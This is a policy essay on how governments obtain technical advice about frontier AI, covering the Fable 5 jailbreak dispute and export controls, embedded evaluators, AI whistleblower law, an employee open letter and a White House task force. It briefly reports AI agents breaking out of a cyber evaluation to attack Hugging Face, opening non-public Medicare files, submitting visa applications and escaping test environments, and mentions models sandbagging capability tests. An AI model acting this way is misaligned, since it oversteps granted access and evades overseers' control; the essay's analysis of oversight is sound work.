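The developer also decides which version the institute gets. A sound test in April can still miss a stronger version that the company finishes in May. Computing power is another constraint, since a test that stops too early will underestimate a model. In June 2026 Anthropic promised the US government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. This would allow longer tests, but the government would rely on the company it was testing for the computing power.

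Even when the tests go well, the results may stay private. NIST's announcement of the May agreements does not state who can stop CAISI from publishing. Under the executive order's framework, access to a model comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements that protect the developer. The government's own cyber benchmarks are classified. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision on publishing those assessments.

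CAISI released some of its findings, then stopped. According to AP, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the reports had ended so suddenly. A developer may now know more than Congress about the government's assessment of its model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could fill some of these gaps. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators while they tested a new model. In September it pledged to accept embedded evaluators, and OpenAI made a similar pledge.

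An evaluator embedded in an AI company could see a model months before release, learn how staff used it and notice if a stronger version existed. But unlike inspectors at nuclear plants, an embedded evaluator has no legal right of access, so a company that volunteers access can later withdraw it.

The pledges are most useful if evaluators can report bad findings outside the company. That depends on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they may warn a government without the company's permission. If the company must approve every disclosure, it can stop evaluators from advising anyone about what they found.

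### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted access to both. The two sides were already on bad terms. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had moved in March to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed, and that the company was suing the Pentagon.

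Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that before the release it worked for weeks with the US government, the UK institute and private organisations, spending thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. A source close to the company told the news site Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody objected.

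A warning from Amazon changed officials' minds. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

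At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. The company now needed permission before giving either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter was private, but it appears to have been an "is informed" letter, according to a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Such a letter tells a particular company that it needs a licence, without the department first writing a general rule. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

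The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic said on 12 June that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, replied that a technique for operating a cyberweapon could hardly be anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

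They also disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. An official told Axios that colleagues had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was told to remove both models within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, but was given no details. Both sides' accounts can be true if Anthropic heard the request and thought the reason too weak. Anthropic has not said in either of its two public statements whether it refused an earlier request.

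A third disagreement concerns China. Tom's Hardware reports that Semafor cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. In his letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes, he said he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

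By then Anthropic had published a fuller account of the technical evidence. It had given other models the tasks from the reported technique, and less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the statement of 12 June, but every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

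The published evidence on the narrow technical question favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert and chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the Amazon report, which Anthropic had given her to read. The government has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders cannot check whether officials knew more.

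CAISI was well placed to settle the matter but seems to have had little influence at the start. Companies raised the alarm by telephone within a day, and at least one of them had a financial stake in the firm it was reporting. CAISI's researchers did test the old and new safeguards, but the public learned their opinion from Anthropic, the company they were testing. Anthropic reports that the researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong".

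### Whether pressure produces better advice

The immediate result was more access for the government. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set up teams for joint research. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the administration had approved. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that the government now had "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not dare cross the White House.

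It is less clear that officials will hear more of what they need to know. Anthropic had submitted its safeguards to government testers and given notice of the release, and it still lost its main new product within three days. Other companies could reasonably conclude that cooperation offers little protection. They may then hand over only the models they must and keep quiet about their doubts, which testers most need to hear.

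The same problem affects companies that test one another's models. After June, researchers who find a jailbreak in a partner's model know that reporting it might get the model taken off the market. Some may hesitate to write it down, and a company that competes with the developer may be tempted to exaggerate it.

The export control order also made official promises harder to believe. Ten days earlier, Trump's executive order had described a voluntary framework and disclaimed mandatory licensing. The disclaimer covered only one section and did not affect the Commerce Department's other legal powers, so the export controls did not formally contradict it. But an administration official then told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration. OpenAI complied with the request to limit GPT-5.6, but said "this kind of government access process" should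 not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

Some of this damage came from the lack of an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do;
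- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same work. With such a scale, officials could have asked for a score on Thursday night and had CAISI check it. The drawback is that the companies are writing the scale the government would use to decide when to worry about their products.

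Pressuring companies probably gets a government more models to test, but it also gives them a reason to be guarded, and testers often need candid conversations with a company to interpret their results. Anthropic says it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a transparent process based on technical facts. A company that knew in advance what would lead to a blocked release would have less to fear from admitting smaller problems.

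### Testers who come from the companies, or go to them

The case for in-house experts is that the public pays them, so they have no employer in the industry to protect. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which the technology executives on the National Security Commission on AI had, but not conflicts arising from past or future jobs in the industry.

Few people know how to test the newest models, and many of them learned at frontier developers. The UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. People also move from the institutes to developers. Kelly, who directed the US institute when it signed its first agreement with Anthropic, later joined Anthropic.

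None of this shows that anyone softened a test. But developers can pay far more than governments, and evaluators who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to antagonize it. Waiting periods between jobs might help, but they would also make the institutes less attractive to people with other offers. Publication, which CAISI has stopped, is a better protection in some ways. When an institute publishes how it ran a test and how many attempts succeeded, other researchers can notice if one company gets gentler treatment than the rest.

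A government can also refuse to hire people from the industry, and CAISI's recent history suggests that this has drawbacks. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as its director. He was out after four days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder explanation from a Commerce official, who thanked Burns and said that the department had decided to go in another direction.

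If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of experience that also qualified him for it. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. An official said the appointment was "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The director of NIST, who had been in office only since the end of June, also took over CAISI, which still had no permanent head in November.

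Government testers also have superiors who may want a particular answer. By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told AP that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

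Others see an advantage in the move, because staff who sit near decision-makers are harder to overlook. In June the centre's work seems to have had less influence than a few telephone calls. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year, roughly what its British counterpart gets, and to let it advise senior officials directly. Its staff could then reach decision-makers without moving into the White House, and Congress could require them to publish their results as a condition of the funding.

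## Researchers who address government without their employer

Government testers depend on what a developer chooses to show them. A researcher who speaks to officials independently can tell them what the company left out. At a New York City Council hearing on AI risks on 5 October 2026, Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to testify for the company. Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, also testified, speaking for himself. Anthropic had no say over his testimony beyond any agreements he had signed.

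### What an employee risks by speaking

Confidentiality agreements usually continue after an employee leaves. They cover most of what a commission would ask about, such as unreleased models, test results and training methods. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company even when the facts are public.

Employees also receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused and risked nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given him little protection.

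In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered risks and to stop punishing staff who went public after other routes had failed. They also wanted staff to have an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A national commission with technical staff could have been that organisation, but the letter did not oblige companies to adopt its proposals.

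Employees who have signed no unusual agreement can still lose their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one can prove retaliation in such a case, and that everyone still at the company notices the dismissal.

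Trade-secret law also applies. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who tells a commission what the next model will probably be able to do is not reporting a violation. A disclosure at an open meeting would not be "in confidence" either.

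Security clearances matter more as governments move AI tests into classified settings. A researcher with a clearance accepts a lifelong duty of secrecy, and a breach can be a crime. The researcher can discuss classified information only with people who have a clearance and a need to know. The National Security Commission on AI received classified briefings, so a commission can meet both requirements if it plans ahead.

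### Whom the law protects, and for telling whom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates frontier AI developers and includes whistleblower protection for some of their staff. New York's general whistleblower law covers every industry. The European Union's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 for confidential and anonymous reports of breaches of the AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

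| Rule | Who has protection | For which disclosures | To which recipients | Would a national commission count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company who can act | Possibly, as a federal authority |
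| New York's labour law, section 740 | Current and former employees and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, including elected councils and federal agencies | Probably |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, Congress and its members, or people in the company who can act | Not as a body |
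| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | People who learned of a breach through their work, including former staff and contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the AI Office, and in limited cases the public | Only if a government gave it the job of receiving reports |

SB 53 covers few people and few dangers. A researcher who trains models and comes across a hazard may fall outside it, because managing such risks is not her job. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the "substantial and specific danger" test in Grassley's bill. Federal law has long used that phrase for government employees, and courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents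 might break out of a cyber evaluation, as they later did in the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee for warning the government.

For a commission, the most important part of the bill is its list of recipients. The U.S. Senate text lists regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, and any member or committee of Congress. The National Security Commission on AI was none of these, since it could neither make nor enforce rules. An employee who briefed a similar body would have no clear protection under the bill, even though Congress had created the body to hear such information.

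An employee's protection therefore depends largely on what kind of body Congress sets up. A select committee of legislators, like the one Senator Hickenlooper proposed, would be a protected recipient. On the mixed commission that Baird proposed, an employee could safely speak to the members of Congress, but perhaps not to the developers or independent experts. The drafters could close this gap in a few words by adding advisory bodies that Congress creates as protected recipients.

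The bill does address the exit agreements of 2024. No contract could waive the rights the bill grants, so a company could not use a non-disparagement clause to punish a protected disclosure. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the secretary of labor, and could sue in federal court if the secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and compensatory damages. The bill protects only lawful acts, so the rules on classified information would still apply.

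Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the proposed federal protections offer no reward for coming forward, unlike the programme for people who report securities fraud. A researcher whose equity is worth far more than her salary might still lose money by speaking, depending on how a court calculated damages.

The bill has support but has not come to a vote. Grassley argued that companies' alleged use of restrictive nondisclosure and severance agreements discouraged staff from making disclosures, and 22 groups backed him in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, he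 tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

Federal law could also weaken what the states have done. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft House package that would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build models. One sponsor's office said the package would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft included its own whistleblower protections, but its authors have since split it into 11 bills, and Congress could pass some without the others.

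The European tool sends reports to the AI Office, which can demand documents from a developer. Protection against retaliation for reports about the AI Act began only in August 2026, nine months after the tool opened. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but European law would probably not protect her from being fired.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an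 international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list of signatories from the day of publication, counts 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total soon reached 1,224. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The list also includes recruiters and sales staff, so its length says less about technical opinion than the senior names do.

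OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore partly a message from employees and partly one from their employers. The 13 signatories of 2024 had asked companies for permission to speak, while many of those who signed in 2026 already had their employer's approval. That approval probably helped attract signatures, but it also means a commission should not count the letter as independent confirmation of what the companies say.

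Even with a chief executive's endorsement, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid online harassment or trouble with a future employer.

The wording also limits the letter's value as technical advice. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could refer to today's security failures or to human extinction. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, replied that the ambiguity was deliberate, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. I think both are right about the ambiguity's effect. An official who read only the letter would learn that many insiders were worried, but not what most of them expected to happen.

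The comments that 70 signatories added are more useful. One Google DeepMind researcher wrote that tests can show whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to disclose more about training and internal use, so that policymakers had the information to decide on a pace. His colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish big gains in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder. A commission could invite Penington to explain this practitioner's judgement about how much improvement is still available.

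The administration does not appear to have replied to the letter directly. It dealt with company executives instead. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that White House officials held regular calls with Altman and with executives at Anthropic, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia urged Trump to keep regulation light. In September, after some lawmakers and chief executives called for a coordinated slowdown, Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president".

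The employees had asked Washington for help because they doubted that companies could pace development together on their own. State legislators were more receptive, but in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the companies to do this.

### Testimony to public bodies

Legislators have used companies' former staff to check what executives tell them. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2024, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, recalled that Altman had sat in his office and assured him that there would be safeguards. Blumenthal then told the witnesses, who included former researchers from OpenAI and Google, that they had seen for themselves where companies fell short (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024).

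One of them, William Saunders, testified to the senators that for long periods at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. A company has little reason to volunteer this in a briefing. Investigators can check the claim by asking for security audits and access records from the time.

Company witnesses and former employees appeared before the same councillors on one day at the New York hearing of October 2026. Meta agreed to attend, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody, despite a subpoena. The company witnesses testified under oath. One company sent Graham, who ran a technical team, and the other three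 sent policy staff.

Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this flippant. The answer was arguably honest, but it did not give the council an estimate it could use.

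The former employees were more direct. Coxon said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, thought there was a reasonably high chance that the companies were building an adversary that might one day be more powerful than China. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Coxon and Kokotajlo criticised a culture of moving fast and fixing things later, which Coxon said suited a photo-sharing app.

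Coxon also signed the July letter, whose signatories said only that society might need the option to buy time. His view may have hardened over the summer, but the difference suggests how much weaker a statement becomes when more than a thousand people, and their employers, have to be comfortable with it.

The reported testimony from New York was mostly about culture and expected disaster. It contained little like Saunders's claim about security, which a council could have investigated. The setting partly explains this, since a witness bound by a confidentiality agreement can state an opinion in public much more safely than a fact.

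Congress is likely to hold more such hearings. Lau and colleagues report that after Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies. Subpoenas can also help witnesses who want to testify, because a private confidentiality agreement generally gives no ground for refusing a valid one. Lawyers therefore sometimes ask a committee to send a "friendly" subpoena to a willing client. The National Security Commission on AI apparently had no power to issue subpoenas.

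### Using the testimony without relying on it

The best argument for this channel is that company witnesses have a reason to leave out the information a commission most needs. Saunders's testimony is a good example of what they might omit. The law may require a developer to report a serious incident, but it doesn't require anyone to report a researcher's doubt about whether a test's results were meaningful.

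The witnesses, however, are not a fair sample. People who resign in alarm are more likely to testify than colleagues who think the risks are under control. thezvi quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn figures, that about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division signed the July letter. The share among senior researchers was clearly higher, but nobody knows what the rest think.

Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so in October 2026 he could not describe its current models from experience. Current employees could, but they risk the most by speaking. A detailed account of a security hole, or of how to get past a model's safeguards, may also help an attacker if the company has not yet fixed the problem.

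Confidential sessions make it easier for current staff to speak by reducing the risk of exposure. Before the New York hearing, Menin invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). A federal commission could do the same, because the open-meetings law also lets advisory committees close a session to protect trade secrets.

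If the commission includes executives from frontier developers, as Baird proposes, a witness might be testifying in front of a senior colleague or a competitor. Commission staff with no ties to the industry could take the evidence instead and give the commissioners a version that does not identify the witness.

Corroboration works well for facts, because staff can put the same question to the company under oath, to a second employee separately, or to a government testing institute. It works less well for forecasts, because two worried researchers who worked in the same office may share an opinion. A commission should therefore seek forecasts from people at different companies, including some who stayed in their jobs and are not alarmed, and ask each what evidence would change their mind.

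The commission should then publish the disagreement. The July letter hid it for the sake of unity, and the National Security Commission on AI approved its public recommendations unanimously. A negotiator who reads that some insiders expect to lose control of AI, while others see a manageable engineering problem, can ask what each group has seen. The negotiator won't know to ask if the commission averages the two views into one cautious sentence.

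## The White House Super Intelligence Force of 2026

On 4 October 2026, the day before the New York hearing, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its name follows a 29 September executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Serving officials lead the task force, so, like the commission Kissinger and Allison proposed, it has to get most of its technical knowledge from outside.

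### Four officials and 120 days

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that the task force has no statutory authority or budget. Its leaders can use the powers and staff of their own agencies.

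All four trained as lawyers. Clayton also has an engineering degree, but he made his career in corporate law and as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Michael was an executive at Uber. Kupor was managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. None of the four has worked as an AI researcher, so they would probably need help to judge whether a low score on a test of dangerous abilities meant that a model was safe or that it had underperformed on purpose.

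The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027. Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report* relays a Wall Street Journal story that the task force must use the 120 days to write a report on the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibility for them. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* cites a White House summary that the task force itself will exist for 120 days. If both are right, the task force will dissolve around the time it reports, unless Trump extends it.

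The leaders divided the work among themselves. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the companies' safety accord.

Clayton told CNBC that he wanted to make sure "we're in dialogue with the frontier labs". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, lists the groups the White House says the task force will consult: frontier developers and other AI companies, consumer and civil liberties groups, "industry stakeholders", and federal and state law enforcement. Independent AI scientists are not on the list. The list also doesn't specify whether companies would send the people who train and test their models or their government relations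 staff, and the New York hearing showed how much that can matter.

The task force may get some technical help from inside the government. If senior officials from the federal AI testing centre move to the White House as planned, Cairncross would have experienced testers working for him while he helps implement the accord.

The public may see little of this, because the open-meetings law probably does not cover a group made up entirely of full-time officials.

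### What six companies promised

Much of the task force's work depends on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and six technology executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the one-page document on 29 September. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

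Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and after release, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
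3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor, and oversees the repairs.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to work out standards. It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it, and it has no penalties or timetable. It allows for the possibility that its measures will later become law.

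None of the accord's four layers requires anyone to report findings to a government official, which is a large gap in a channel for technical advice. The first three layers could produce the knowledge a government needs, such as an outside auditor's finding that a company's monitoring had missed something, but the findings go to the company's own board. The company would also presumably choose and pay its auditor, although a board committee that took the job seriously could protect the auditor from managers who disliked the result.

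Kupor seems to have recognised the problem. In a 12 October interview summarised by MeriTalk, he suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify and enforce compliance. He said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. He did not say who would verify compliance. A task force without a budget can't hire inspectors, so it would have to rely on the testing centre, which needs the companies' consent, or on investigators such as Ferguson's at the FTC.

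### The report from the president's advisers

At its first meeting the task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a standing group of outside advisers to the president. The report has three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both peaceful and harmful purposes; and "model control and accountability".

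The three subjects need different expertise. The government employs many specialists in cybersecurity and biological weapons, and can check much of what a company tells it about either. But developers hold most of the evidence about model control, which is whether they can keep an AI system within the limits they set.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the administration's former AI czar, will lead the study. He co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who used to work for Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team tasked with keeping the US safe* lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the members.

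Huang and Su run the companies that design many of the chips on which developers train AI. Both are engineers who could tell the government a good deal about how much computing power the next models will need and who can buy it. Their companies will also sell more chips if training continues to grow. Zuckerberg runs a frontier developer, so a chapter on accountability would include advice to the president on how to hold Zuckerberg's own company to account. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord, and both had already urged Trump to keep regulation light.

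Federal ethics rules probably permit this, because they treat broad policy differently from a decision about one company. The council could reduce the problem by leaving the chapter on model control to members without a stake in an AI company, or by publishing the evidence each company submitted.

Huang's case also shows that an adviser may depend on the person he advises. He resigned from Nvidia on 12 November. According to Lau and colleagues, he returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the board directly. If Huang takes part in the study, he may find it hard to give Trump unwelcome advice.

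The council does not appear to have published the report by early December.

### When a company has to tell the government

Michael probably has the most practical job on the task force. His committee is to develop protocols for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Yeni Safak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* adds that the task force will review how companies report such events now and recommend improvements within existing law, so a protocol of this kind would create no new legal duty.

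The task force dealt with its first case the same week. After an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate repairs.

In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

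Those 84 days contain two delays. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out what its agent had done, depending on when in August it learned. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A reporting protocol would shorten only the second delay. To shorten the first, someone has to watch what agents do and read the logs soon afterwards, which is the job of the accord's first two layers.

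The first delay did more harm than the second. In July, before OpenAI knew about the files, its agents attacked Hugging Face. If staff had caught the June event within a day or two, they could have checked whether their other tests had similar weaknesses, and officials could have asked other developers to do the same. By September, officials could do little with the news except investigate.

Existing reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident. California's SB 53 gives the developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A similar federal rule might have saved up to 25 days in the Medicare case, or none if OpenAI learned of the event late in August. SB 53 itself would probably not have applied, since its definition of a critical incident centres on death,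 injury and catastrophic risk. To be of much use as an early warning, Michael's protocol would need to cover events such as an agent reading files it should not see, which show that a company's controls have failed before anyone is hurt.

It would also have to deal with victims abroad, because a protocol for notifying the US government does not by itself inform the Australian government. The planned US–Chinese channel for AI incidents is also limited, because American officials cannot warn the Chinese government about an event that no company has reported to them.

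The last difficulty is that reporting may expose a company to enforcement. Ferguson's FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments, and he heads the task force's committee on law enforcement. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own super intelligence task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that it will organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and serve as its main contact with Clayton's group. Because a candid early warning to Michael may soon reach both a regulator and prosecutors, a company's lawyers may advise waiting until it knows exactly what happened, which could take weeks.

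American aviation handles this by separating the two functions. Pilots can report safety lapses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The task force has so far announced only the threat of penalties, but it could similarly offer companies leniency only if they report promptly.

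### The case for a small group near the president

The task force began work quickly. Its charter came eleven days after Trump's announcement, whereas the 2018–2021 commission first met about seven months after the law that created it. A report in February 2027 would describe models that companies still use, which is a serious advantage in a subject where test results go out of date within a month.

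The force also brings together offices that had been working separately. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes how responsibility for AI security in the summer of 2026 was split among Wiles, the science adviser's office and the national cyber director's office, which has a few dozen staff and had lost some of its AI specialists. During the dispute over Anthropic's models in June, companies telephoned whichever senior officials they knew, but they now have an obvious place to take a warning.

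Clayton's main job as head of national intelligence may also help. He can compare what a company reports with what the intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers or Chinese AI projects, without waiting for clearance. A commission of private citizens could get such material only in briefings. The task force answers directly to Trump, who decides whether to negotiate with China, so its conclusions can reach him without passing through a chain of departments.

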